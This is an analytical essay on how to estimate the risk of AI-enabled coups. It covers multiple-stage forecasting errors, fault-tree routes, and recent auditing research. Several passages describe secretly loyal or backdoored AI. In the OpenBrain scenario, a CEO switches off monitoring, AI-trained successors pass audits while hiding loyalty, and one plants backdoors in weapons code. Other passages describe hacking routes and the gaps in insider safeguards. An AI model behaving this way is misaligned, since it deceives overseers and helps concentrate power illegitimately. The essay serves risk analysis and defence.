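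By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied 25%. Yudkowsky mainly objects to that 25%. In most of the futures where Trump survives four stages, he is a much stronger candidate than Silver thought, and Silver should have allowed for this when he chose figures for the last two, even though Trump may have looked like a long shot in August.

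This mistake explains only part of the low forecast. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used 75% for the last two together, he would have got 4.7%. Even 100% for the last two would have given only 6.25%. Silver later decided that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been reasonable, according to a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter thread. To reach that range with 75% for the last two stages, he would have needed between 60% and 67% for each of the first four. The 75% is also a bit high for an August forecast, because the markets in March reflected how well Trump was doing and who his remaining rivals were, while a forecaster in August could only average over all the ways he might have got that far.

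In the review of his mistakes quoted in Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016), Silver instead blamed his reliance on educated guesses without a statistical model for his early odds, and his slowness to change his mind. His estimate had reached only 12% or 13% by late January, just before voting began. Sam Wang, in Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, thought that a forecaster could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July and January. A forecaster using any method can make the mistake of publishing a number and not updating it.

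Trump's win also doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* points out that improbable events happen all the time, though it also says Silver's figure was far off. The win was six times as likely if the right figure was 12% as it was if the right figure was 2%. That is decent evidence against Silver's forecast but very little evidence about the method, which people use for thousands of other questions.

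### How a chain comes out too low

Yudkowsky's charge combines three mistakes, and they need different remedies.

One mistake is updating too little on the earlier steps. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The chance of heads on any one toss is 75%, and multiplying 75% by itself six times gives an 18% chance of six heads in a row. The right answer is 51%, because the two-headed coin always lands heads. Each head makes the two-headed coin more likely, so the conditional probability of heads rises from 75% on the first toss to 83%, 90%, 94%, 97% and 98% on the next five. Most people know they should use conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky thinks imagining a surprise changes people's minds much less than living through it does.

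Another mistake is leaving out alternative ways to reach a stage. Silver's sixth stage allowed for a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates in the fifth to make that fight unnecessary. A forecaster who assigns a 50% probability to a step the candidate can skip halves the estimate without good reason.

People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 1. Someone who wants to sound suitably uncertain may give 70% or 80% to things nearly sure to happen, and the resulting underestimate grows with the number of steps.

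| Number of steps | 50% each | 70% each | 90% each | 95% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 34% | 73% | 86% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 12% | 53% | 74% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 1.4% | 28% | 54% |

Six steps at 90% each give a total of only about 53%, though they look like a strong case. For the total to be 90%, the six steps have to average about 98%, which sounds overconfident even when it is correct. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Splitting a step doesn't change the total if the parts get the right probabilities (a 50% step becomes two steps of about 71% each), but few people raise their estimates that much.

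Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also make an estimate too high, which Yudkowsky's account of the fallacy does not mention. Carlsmith's example of a truly conjunctive claim is that next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, a shark will be eating you when lightning strikes. Someone who gives each of those three events 10% because they are unwilling to go lower will put the chance at 1 in 1,000.

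### Soares against Carlsmith

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which includes Carlsmith's replies, Soares criticised Carlsmith's 5% estimate for an AI takeover as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps pushes the overall probability towards 1 in 2ⁿ. This gives about 1.5% for the six premises in Carlsmith's report and 12.5% for a three-premise version in its appendix. Because 5% lies between these figures, Soares worried that the estimate came mostly from the method.

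Carlsmith's figures fit the multiple-stage fallacy less well than Soares suggested. They average about 61% and range from 40% to 95%. Carlsmith also got about 5% from both versions of his argument, although by Soares's reasoning the shorter version should have given a figure several times higher. This agreement is weak evidence, because Carlsmith may have chosen the figures for one version to match the other.

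Soares also tried both versions. With three premises he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With six he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He took the gap as a sign that he had not raised his conditional probabilities enough. That gap is small compared with the one between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Carlsmith explained the larger gap by saying that he was more optimistic about many separate things, such as how hard it is to give AI the right goals and how quickly AI will improve, and so saw a substantial chance of "no" on premises where Soares was above 90%.

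Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are conjunctive, and that the skill lies in dividing an argument into only as many steps as there are separate things it needs. If one underlying fact would make several steps likely together, that fact should become a premise. For Trump, the premise might have been that he was a really effective campaigner, with some allowance for the chance that he could win without being one. Carlsmith accepted that he might have missed a fact like this in his own argument. He was considering a higher probability that AI would go on to disempower everyone, because if it had already done a trillion dollars of damage, it may be able to go much further. But he did not think that catastrophes outside his six premises made up anything close to half the risk.

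Soares then raised a problem that applies to every chain. Carlsmith had tried stating his argument positively, so that humanity survives if any one of several things goes well. Soares pointed out that this only reverses the bias, because six roughly even chances of survival imply a 63 in 64 chance that at least one goes well. He advised also listing conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. Surviving until 2070, for instance, might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. At 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity pretty clearly doesn't need all three.

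Soares developed the idea in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), posted under the name So8res. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, because the state of the world, the technical work and the internal politics of the leading organisation all have to be good enough, and each of these depends on several other things. He expected readers to accuse him of the same fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the requirements are correlated, since a world competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others, and said that his estimate of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. One commenter, titotal, objected that the argument assumes an early rogue AI would be sure to defeat humanity, a premise Soares had not listed.

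The estimate for coups also depends heavily on whether one lists the conditions for a coup or the conditions for avoiding one. A list of what the United States needs in order to avoid an AI-enabled coup until 2040 might include company boards that can restrain their chief executives, a Congress that can restrain the president, military AI that refuses illegal orders, auditors who can find secret loyalties, secure military networks, and several competing AI companies. At 90% each, the chance of having all six is 53%, which seems to leave a 47% chance of a coup. The chain of premises for a coup, at 70% each, gives a 12% chance. Neither set of probabilities looks extreme, but the two estimates can't both be right.

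The list of safeguards is at fault here. If auditors can't find secret loyalties, it doesn't follow that anybody has created one or that the systems have reached the army. The failure of most safeguards on the list raises the risk of a coup, but a coup still needs a willing person and a complete route. Soares's list supports a stronger conclusion because he thinks an AI with the wrong goals would cause a catastrophe without anybody deciding that it should. He left deliberate misuse out of his 90% estimate, saying he would feel fairly optimistic about how reasonable the people in charge would be if humanity cleared all the other hurdles. That judgement concerns the coup chain's premise that somebody is willing, and he gave no number for it.

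### In defence of multiplying

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is an identity, so it holds however strongly the steps are related. If a chain gives the wrong probability that all its premises are true, at least one of the figures is wrong. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore that people can't supply good figures.

Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends the method. In an earlier post, Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. Yudkowsky called that post an absolutely ridiculous and egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each figure conditional on the earlier steps going right, and that he had let this change his mind. For example, he thought a simulation of him was unlikely to be too expensive to run, because a society able to simulate him would probably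 have cheap and powerful computers. He saw only one realistic path to revival, so he had no important alternatives to add. He had also set the probability at which he would sign up before he built the model, which is a good protection against adding stages until the answer suits you.

Kaufman said it is really hard to think as though you had watched the earlier steps happen. His first attempt also had so many "other" categories of failure that together they gave a 75% chance of failing for unnamed reasons. This suggests that catch-all categories deserve as much suspicion as long lists.

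His best evidence that the method can work comes from business. Companies predict how many website visitors will buy something by estimating each step in turn, which he says works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a company can often count the people who reach each step, so its conditional probabilities come from observation. There are no comparable records of company heads who gained control of superhuman AI, so the coup chain lacks the data that makes these sales forecasts good.

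Kaufman asked readers for more examples of the method working or failing. Yudkowsky had offered two, but one was Kaufman's own post, which can't count as a failed forecast until we know whether frozen people can be revived. The other, Silver's column, is not enough to show that chains usually give estimates that are too low.

### Why guessing the whole thing isn't safer

Psychologists have found a bias in the opposite direction. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of a compound event to be too close to the probabilities of its parts, so they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

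Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), described a likely reason people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. People often estimate a number by adjusting one they already have, and they tend not to adjust it enough. If each of seven draws has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 48%, but someone who starts from 90% will probably stop well above 48%. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (2013), gave people more experience with the individual events. The participants' estimates then tracked the true probabilities more closely, but were still too high. Beyth-Marom, in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (1981), varied whether the events were unique or repeated and whether one caused another, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations.

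A direct guess at the probability of a detailed coup story will probably be too high, but splitting the story into steps can overcorrect if the probability given to each step is too low. For a coup by any of several routes, a direct guess is likely to be too low, and a long list of routes can make the estimate too high if each route is given too high a probability (the reverse multiple-stage fallacy). It is therefore worth comparing a direct guess with a multiplied estimate, since they tend to err in opposite directions.

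### Updating along the coup chain

The six premises are that AI surpasses top experts, a few people control it, one of them is willing to seize power, they gain the means to do so, safeguards and opponents fail, and the plotters stay in power for a year. An estimator has to imagine a world that has already changed a great deal when choosing a probability for each premise after the first.

If a company head already has exclusive access to the best AI and it obeys him, his willingness to take power illegitimately depends on his character. In an example with invented numbers, he is ambitious in 100 of 1,000 possible futures and an ordinary executive in the other 900. He has a 60% chance of being willing if he is ambitious and a 5% chance if he is ordinary, so a company head picked at random is willing about 10% of the time.

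An ambitious executive is more likely than an ordinary one to reach this position, because he will push colleagues out and keep the best systems for himself. Suppose that 30% of 100 ambitious executives and 5% of 900 ordinary ones reach it, which gives 30 ambitious and 45 ordinary. If 60% of the ambitious ones and 5% of the ordinary ones are willing to attempt a coup, about 20 of the 75 are willing, or 27%. The position may also make executives more willing. Davidson and colleagues expect many plotters to be opportunists, so suppose that the prospect of easy success raises the two chances to 80% and 15%. Then about 31 of the 75 are willing, or 41%.

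Someone who used 10% here would make Yudkowsky's mistake and get a total four times too low. But it would also be a mistake to say that anybody with such power would surely use it, since 44 of the 75 in these numbers don't. The estimate should also depend on how the executive got that power. If high costs drove out the rival companies and government security rules kept everyone else away from the best systems, an ordinary executive would be as likely to hold this position as an ambitious one. The figure would then be about 21%, and all of the increase would come from temptation. To update properly, an estimator has to explain why the earlier steps make the next one more likely and estimate by how much, rather than assume the worst.

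Later premises have a separate reason to be correlated, which is that a plotter chooses the route. Carlsmith made the same point about a chief executive with a very specific plan for his company, which is more likely to succeed than its detail suggests because the person predicting it can also push for it. Davidson gave a 40% chance to each of his two hard steps, an executive building a secret loyalty and the plan then working. An executive who goes ahead has presumably thought about whether he can get away with it, and has superhuman advice. If that raises the chance of the second step to 60%, Davidson's total rises from 10% to 15%.

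Weak institutions could make several premises more likely at once, such as that a few people gain control, that a willing plotter gains the means and that opponents fail. Suppose there is an even chance that American institutions will be weak when the AI arrives. If they are weak, each of these three premises has an independent 80% chance of being true, and if they are strong, each has an independent 20% chance. Each premise is then 50% likely overall, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 26%, the product of the conditional probabilities 50%, 68% and 76%. As with Trump's campaigning, the estimator could make the strength of institutions a premise and argue about it openly.

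The earlier steps can also make the later ones less likely, if they frighten people. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about whether this would happen with AI takeover. Soares expected society to waste any warning, as he thought it had with Covid-19, because governments had still not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to how strongly countries reacted to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, nuclear accidents much smaller than the pandemic. A company head who visibly shut his colleagues out might provoke the government to step in, which would make the fourth and fifth premises less likely. A secret loyalty would give no such warning until somebody found it, and this difference is lost if both cases share one conditional probability.

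Alternative ways to reach a stage matter less for the six-premise chain, because its wording already covers most of them. For a narrower chain, the overall risk of an AI-enabled coup is the chain's total divided by the chance that such a coup, if it happened, would fit the premises. If a chain about secretly loyal military AI gives 4%, and only 40% of successful AI-enabled coups would happen that way, the overall risk is 10%. Carlsmith's allowance of one or two percentage points for missed scenarios implies that 71% to 83% of the catastrophes he had in mind would satisfy his premises.

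Reluctance to assign probabilities near 1 probably distorts the estimate most at the end of the chain. Once a plotter controls a robot army and has beaten the courts, the remaining soldiers and his rivals, his chance of lasting a year may be 90% or 95%, and an estimate of 60% would be too cautious. For the willingness premise, the danger is setting the probability too high, because the right figure for some plotters could be 2%.

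### A checklist for any coup estimate

1. Guess the probability of the whole event before multiplying anything, and write it down. If the product is far away from it, find the premise that you don't really believe.
2. For each figure, describe the world in which all the earlier premises have come true: who holds what, in which year, and how they got it. If the description would fit this morning's newspaper, the figure isn't conditional.
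3. Look for one fact that would make several premises true together, such as weak institutions, a very large lead for one company or an unusually ruthless leader. Work out the total with that fact and without it, then take the weighted average.
4. Ask whether each step would be visible, and who would react. Lower the later figures only for the steps that people would notice.
5. Imagine that the coup has happened, and ask how often it would fit the premises. Divide by that share.
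6. Split one premise in two, or merge two into one, and estimate again from scratch. A total that moves a lot is coming from the layout.
7. Look hard at every figure between 40% and 60%. If it only means "I don't know", think about that premise again, and allow yourself 95% or 2% where the reasons support it.
8. List what would have to go right to prevent a coup, and cross out anything whose failure would not produce one without further steps.
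9. When one of the premises comes true or fails in the real world, redo all the figures after it. Silver's forecast for Trump was still only 12% or 13% on the eve of the first vote.

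## Drawing the separate routes to a coup

The premise that plotters gain a means of force or of political control covers plots with little in common. Davidson and colleagues describe six, and say the list is not exhaustive. Four use military AI, and two are older kinds of coup that AI would make easier. The six differ in who the plotter is, what he has to do, and what he can do without. The last difference deserves the most attention, because a precaution is useless against a plotter who doesn't need the thing it protects.

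### Four routes through military AI

The simplest route is open to a head of state or a senior officer. The army replaces many of its soldiers with autonomous systems that give too much weight to one person's orders, and that person orders them to break the law. The leader doesn't need to hide anything in the software or have better AI than rivals. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen even though armies know that a sound command structure matters. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping it within the law. A robot that nobody could use in a coup would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was legal, and people may not want to trust a machine with that judgement. The leader could also use AI to help write a justification that the robots would accept.

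A company head has no right to command soldiers, so he needs military AI systems that are secretly loyal to him. Once his company's internal AI has passed that loyalty on to systems that the army vets and buys, he can give the order. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could try the same thing. This route requires no public office, and a carefully designed command structure would not stop the plotter, because his robots would only pretend to follow it. Even a thorough audit of the army's purchases could come too late. If the company's internal systems were already loyal to him, they could have put a lot of work into getting their successors through the tests.

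To take power by hacking, a plotter needs much better hacking AI than anyone else has, and an army with enough autonomous systems to be worth taking over. He doesn't need a flawed command structure or a secret loyalty. He finds weaknesses in many of the systems, attacks them all at once, disables some and uses the rest. Breaking into so many machines is more plausible if one project's AI designed most of them in a hurry, because the machines may then share software and therefore weaknesses. In the scenario Davidson and colleagues give, a president has kept the best hacking tools for himself and a few officials. When the legislature opposes him, he breaks into his own army's robots and imposes martial law. A commander-in-chief would have little reason to do this unless the robots would have refused a direct order, so a well-designed command structure could push him towards hacking without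 stopping him.

These three plotters all depend on the state's army having already deployed autonomous systems, but a plotter who builds his own force does not. Today a private army would take many people and a long time to build, and the government would notice. Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove both obstacles, because one project's systems might do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots could do the manufacturing. In one of their examples, a head of state abuses procurement rules to build himself a personal guard. In the other, an AI company automates its own research and then most other work, takes in trillions of dollars, and builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones to neutralise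 key officials. Everyone can see the factories, and only the use he finds for them is a surprise. He needs a very large lead in AI and an industrial base of his own, while plotters on the other three routes can rely on the army for both.

### Two routes that still depend on people

In the executive coup that Davidson and colleagues describe, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new government agency and keeps the best AI political strategist for himself. His party wins landslide victories. He uses AI to watch the population and to bring selective lawsuits against opponents, then secretly launches a cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power, and claims emergency powers. After that, he dissolves the legislature. He needs a large part of the public to vote for him and the rest to put up with him, but he doesn't need robots or AI systems with hidden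 loyalties.

A leader may not need better AI than his opponents. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, and cheap AI labour would let him enforce the law against whomever he chose. Loyal AI could also replace officials in bodies meant to check him, such as electoral commissions.

In the military coup, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army relies on and make it announce that the coup has already succeeded. For this to work, one adviser has to be so much better than its competitors that nearly everyone uses it, and the plotters have to include the few officers cleared to use the best hacking tools. They also need the other soldiers not to intervene, but they don't need robots or a political following.

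Davidson and colleagues add that AI could make ordinary coups more frequent without helping any particular plotter. It might cause mass unemployment or sharpen rivalries between countries. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might also care less about its citizens, as governments with large oil revenues often do. But if officers with rifles overthrew a government because AI had caused a depression, that would not be an AI-enabled coup as defined here, since AI would have given them a motive but no new means.

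### An "or" of several "ands"

Secret loyalties and exclusive access are only risk factors for a coup, and an automated army is a condition of three of the six routes and irrelevant to the other three. Suppose someone thinks that by 2040 there is a 30% chance of secret loyalties in important AI systems, a 50% chance that a few people have exclusive access, and a 60% chance of an automated army. If they treat these as three independent routes, they get an 86% chance of a coup, even though all three could be true in a country where nobody ever attempts one.

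Engineers diagram this kind of problem with a fault tree, which starts with a failure at the top, such as a gas alarm that doesn't go off, and works down to its causes. An "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together. A presentation from the University of Nottingham defines a minimal cut set as a necessary and sufficient list of component failures that brings the system down. One of its examples has two such lists, so the system fails if components B and D both fail or if A, B and C all fail. B is on both lists, so the system won't fail as long as B works.

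The tree for coups has the same shape, with capable AI in B's place:

capable AI **and** { [automated army **and** (loyal command structure **or** secret loyalty **or** hacking)] **or** private robot force **or** executive coup **or** deceived human army }

Each route also needs its own willing plotter and reasons why the opposition fails and the new ruler stays in power. The table shows the conditions that distinguish the routes.

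| Route | Likely plotter | Army already uses autonomous AI | Large lead in AI | Secret loyalty | High office or command | People who go along |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal command structure | Head of state or senior officer | Needed | Helps | No | Needed | No |
| Secret loyalties | Head of an AI company | Needed | Helps | Needed | No | No |
| Hacking | Anyone with the best hacking AI | Needed | Needed | No | No | No |
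| Secret build-out | Company head or senior official | No | Needed | No | No | No |
| Executive coup | Head of state | No | Helps | No | Needed | Needed |
| Military coup with AI help | A few officers | No, only an AI adviser | Needed, unless the adviser is secretly loyal | Can replace the lead | Needed | Needed |

Keeping a country's army human would close the top three routes but leave the bottom three open. No condition in the table is needed for every route, so a single chain could cover them all only if its premises were worded very broadly. A large lead in AI comes closest, since it is needed or useful for every route.

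The routes also call for different safeguards. Davidson and colleagues propose splitting control of military AI among several people to guard against a loyal command structure, and buying military AI from several independent developers to guard against secret loyalties. To prevent hacking, they would use the most powerful hacking AI to secure critical systems before the army deploys robots widely. To prevent a private build-out, they would put weapons research under government oversight. They list only two rules as useful against every route: AI systems should follow the law, and many people should have access to AI that is good at strategy.

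### A company head's route, step by step

One route can contain many steps. The AI Futures Project's story about a company head begins in July 2027 at the fictional company OpenBrain, where AI does most of the research. The chief executive expects the government to take control from him soon. He has a copy of the company's AI, Agent-3, that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He asks it whether he could make the company's future systems loyal to him. The main obstacle is the company's security, in which other AI systems watch for spies and suspicious behaviour and report to human staff.

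In August he pretends to be investigating spies, and a few submissive employees give him the permissions he lacks. He switches off some of the monitoring, and copies of Agent-3 use doctored data to train the next system, Agent-4, to serve him. Later that year the president sets up an oversight committee, which takes away the chief executive's special access and leaves him with one vote among several. The committee comes too late, because Agent-4 is already loyal to him and makes its successor, Agent-5, loyal too.

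Early in 2028 the government effectively shuts down the rival American projects and gives their computers to OpenBrain. The rivals' chief executives distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and insist on using their own AI to audit Agent-5, but Agent-5 is more capable than the systems testing it and passes. The Pentagon is reluctant to put Agent-5 into weapons, so it asks Agent-5 to develop simpler AI for the weapons. Agent-5 hides back doors in the code. A politician close to OpenBrain's chief executive wins the presidential election that year.

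At this point he could take power by force, using the weapons, or politically, since Agent-5 has been shaping public opinion in his favour. Instead of openly doing either, he replaces the president's advisers one at a time with loyalists, until he makes all the real decisions and the president only signs them.

This story requires a long list of things to go right, but many of them have substitutes. According to the AI Futures Project, the chief executive could have quietly rewritten the company's internal specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave, so that conflicts between its rules resolved in his favour. Instead of lobbying the government to shut down his rivals, he could have outbid them for new chips. He could also have recruited a few lieutenants. Because many of the steps could happen in more than one way, the route is more likely than this particular story.

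The ending is harder to place. The plot starts in the table's second row, with secret loyalties that reach the army, but the chief executive never uses the army. The result is closer to an executive coup, though he holds no elected office. It counts as a coup only if he has "illegitimate control" of a government whose president won an election. It probably should count, because his AI secretly manipulated the public and had a back door into the army's weapons. But people who agreed on every step of the plot could still disagree about whether to count it.

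The table also has no column for the plotter's trust in his AI. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI loyal to the chief executive looks the same from the outside as one that is using him, so a cautious plotter might give up on any of the first four routes.

### When several dangers combine

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, told 80,000 Hours that she was very concerned about such power grabs but expected two messier developments to matter a lot too. First, AI will make some people extremely rich, and they can use their wealth to gain other kinds of power. Second, the public may lose its ability to understand what is going on, either because technology changes too fast or because powerful people deliberately confuse everyone. Hadshar said this could keep people from working together to prevent extreme concentration of power, even though almost nobody wants it, because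 they wouldn't know it was happening.

In her scenario, the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, relying increasingly on biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so the candidates approve of those companies. Voters have no jobs and choose whoever offers the best handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Democracy ended gradually, without a conventional coup.

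Hadshar thinks wealth, weakened understanding and power grabs are most dangerous in combination, a view somewhere between a chain and a list of separate routes. Suppose each of the three has an independent 30% chance of happening on a dangerous scale. The chance of disaster is then 2.7% if all three are necessary, about 22% if any two are enough, and 66% if any one is enough. Engineers draw the two-of-three case with a gate that opens when a set number of its inputs occur. Even that simplifies her view, since the danger presumably grows with the size of each.

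In a coup estimate, wealth and public confusion mostly belong inside the individual routes, where they make opponents less likely to notice and stop a plot. Her picture of rule by oligarchs mostly falls outside the definition of a coup, because it may not involve a seizure of power. Someone who worries about that future should expect their estimate of extreme power concentration to be higher than their estimate of an AI-enabled coup.

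### Routes missing from the list

A list of routes gives too low a total if it leaves out a way for a coup to happen, and people are bad at noticing such omissions. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), one group of students saw six named causes, such as a battery problem, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause. Two more groups saw diagrams with three of the six named causes missing.

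The students who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "other" and another 39% under three causes that were missing from one of the shorter diagrams. The students who saw that shorter diagram should therefore have put 46.8% under "other". They put only twice 7.8% there, and assigned most of the missing 39% to the three causes they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

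The students' answers had to add up to 100, so these figures don't show that they underestimated the overall risk. A second study does show this, because people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail overall.

This is a problem for anyone who corrects an incomplete list by dividing its total by the share of coups it covers. The three causes that stayed visible accounted for about 53% of failures in the full diagram, but students who saw only those three gave them roughly 84%. If someone's listed routes to a coup add up to 10%, dividing by 84% gives a total risk of 12%, while dividing by 53% gives 19%. Coup estimators may do worse than the mechanics, because the mechanics had experience with many cars that wouldn't start.

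Some missing routes are easy to find. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project describes a way for the company head to become president without an election, loosely based on Gerald Ford's rise in the 1970s. The vice president resigns over a scandal that the AI has found or invented, the president nominates the company head as a replacement on the AI's advice, and then the president leaves office too. This route needs neither an army nor a popular following, and it fits none of the six rows well. The team also suggests that a company head might make AI loyal to him without hiding it very carefully, because the employees who noticed would either support him or feel unable to object.

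To estimate how many routes are still missing, two people can write lists separately. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If one person lists six routes, the other lists five, and four are on both lists, the estimate is 7.5 routes in total, while the two lists together contain seven. The real number is probably higher, because people who have read the same reports tend to think of the same routes.

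Adding more stories can also mislead readers. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about burying nuclear waste by explaining how unlikely each kind of leak is. The audience may go home thinking mainly about how many kinds of leak there are. Someone who has just read six vivid accounts of a coup may likewise think mainly about how many ways one could happen. It is better to give "other routes" its own probability, larger than feels natural, than to invent a seventh and eighth story to justify a higher total.

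### Counting the same plot twice

The same experiments found an error that makes totals too high. When Slovic and colleagues split one branch of car problems into two, people judged that those problems caused about 30% more failures. Coup routes are easy to split in this way. An estimator could list "a coup by the president" and "a coup by hacking military robots" as separate routes and give each 5%, but a president who hacks his own army belongs to both. The fictional Dr Reeves would appear three times on a list of coups by risk factor, because he has AI workers openly loyal to him, exclusive access to an AI adviser, and secretly loyal robots in the army.

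An estimator can avoid this by sorting all the plots in one way, either by plotter or by means, and putting each imagined coup in only one place. The table sorts them by the means that gives the plotter control, so Reeves's plot belongs under secret loyalties. His exclusive access is one reason that route is likely to work for him.

The engineers' rule about minimal lists also applies to these routes. If a president with loyal robots can take power without anyone's help, then "a president with loyal robots and a friendly legislature" is not a separate route, because its probability is already in the total. If he needs the legislature, the estimator should keep the longer version and delete the shorter one.

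Even when the routes on the list are distinct, two of them can be open in the same future. Suppose a company head could take power through secretly loyal military AI in 4% of futures and with drones from his own factories in 3%, and that both routes are open to him in 2%. Together the two routes add 5 percentage points to the estimate, not 7.

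## What the evidence says about the steps

Most of the evidence on the steps of these routes appeared after April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues published their report. None of it measures the probability of a coup, and most of it concerns the United States. An estimator can still use it to decide whether to raise or lower a particular figure from what the 2025 report alone would have suggested. The same piece of evidence can raise the estimate for one route and lower it for another, so an estimator should apply it only to the step it concerns.

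### Could a secret loyalty stay hidden?

Someone who builds a secret loyalty into an AI system has to hide it from colleagues, customers and auditors. To study how hard this is, researchers run auditing games, in which some of them train a model to have a hidden behaviour and others try to find it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes an early game by Marks and colleagues in which auditors could recover hidden objectives by studying the model's internal workings, but never by asking the model about them directly.

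*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger version, in which an AI investigator tries different tools on 56 language models with hidden behaviours. The investigator did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the investigator. Its success also varied greatly with how the researchers trained the behaviour into the model.

Lamerton and Roger published the first test of this kind on secret loyalties in May 2026. Their black-box audits rarely found the loyalty, though they did better when the auditors knew whom it served. Screening the training data did reveal it. An outside auditor usually sees only the finished model, and Lamerton and Roger cite an argument by Casper and colleagues that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. People inside the company can look at the training data, unless the plotter controls who sees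 it. The audits' poor results are therefore more relevant to a chief executive's chances of hiding a loyalty than to those of a single disloyal engineer.

The models in this test were small and the loyalty was narrow. A coup would need an AI that could work out what would help whoever it was loyal to, even in situations nobody had planned for. Such a loyalty would show in many more situations, but a much more capable AI would also be better at concealing it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as open questions whether studying a model's internals can detect secret loyalties and whether developers can remove them.

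*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses an auditing game to compare tools, and cautions that success with implanted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. This standard objection to auditing games is serious for anyone asking whether auditors would catch an AI that had developed bad goals by accident. It matters less for coups, because a secret loyalty is an implanted behaviour. The remaining worry is that a company has far more skill and computing power to put into hiding one than the researchers who build these games have.

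According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a deployed frontier model systematically looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far from helping that person seize power, and people noticed the behavior, but only after the model had reached the public. It may or may not have been intended.

Davidson told AXRP that fear of discovery might last a long time. A company could train a loyal model that passes every test, then be caught five years later when somebody runs a better test on a stored copy. He thought superintelligent AI would probably find a way to avoid discovery at some point, but that a plotter might still risk being caught for most of the period of rapid AI progress. He also suggested that an easy precaution is to keep the staff who train a model from seeing the tests that other staff will use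 on it.

This evidence raises the probability that a secret loyalty would pass an outside audit much more than it raises the probability that the company's own staff would miss it.

### Could the loyalty reach the weapons?

A secretly loyal chatbot has no physical force of its own, and in the interview with AXRP, Davidson doubted that a company's general-purpose model would ever control military drones directly. He expected the armed forces to use hundreds of specialised AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment that interact in complicated ways. The company's AI would have to help design these systems so that one small group could eventually control them all, while contractors checked the designs using human reviewers or simpler AI. Davidson also hoped that the military would be looking for this kind of tampering, since it might worry about Chinese spies inside the AI companies. He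 said that keeping control of the whole system "might be really hard" and might turn out to be impossible.

A new Pentagon rule supports him. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the Pentagon now treats code written by AI as unverified. A human has to review and approve any AI-made change to safety-critical or security-critical functions, and each project has to record the models and important datasets it used. If somebody discovered a secret loyalty in a model, investigators could use those records to find the military software it had worked on. The human review is less useful when there is more code than anyone can read, because the reviewer will probably ask another AI for help.

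Safeguards against insiders also lag behind the use of AI. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) points out that the US government continuously vets people with security clearances and monitors what they do on classified networks. The rules for this mostly define an insider as a person, so they may not cover AI at all. Yet AI models run on classified networks, and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, has more than 1.3 million users. The paper is about AI that goes wrong by itself, but the same gap would let through an AI that serves somebody outside the chain of command.

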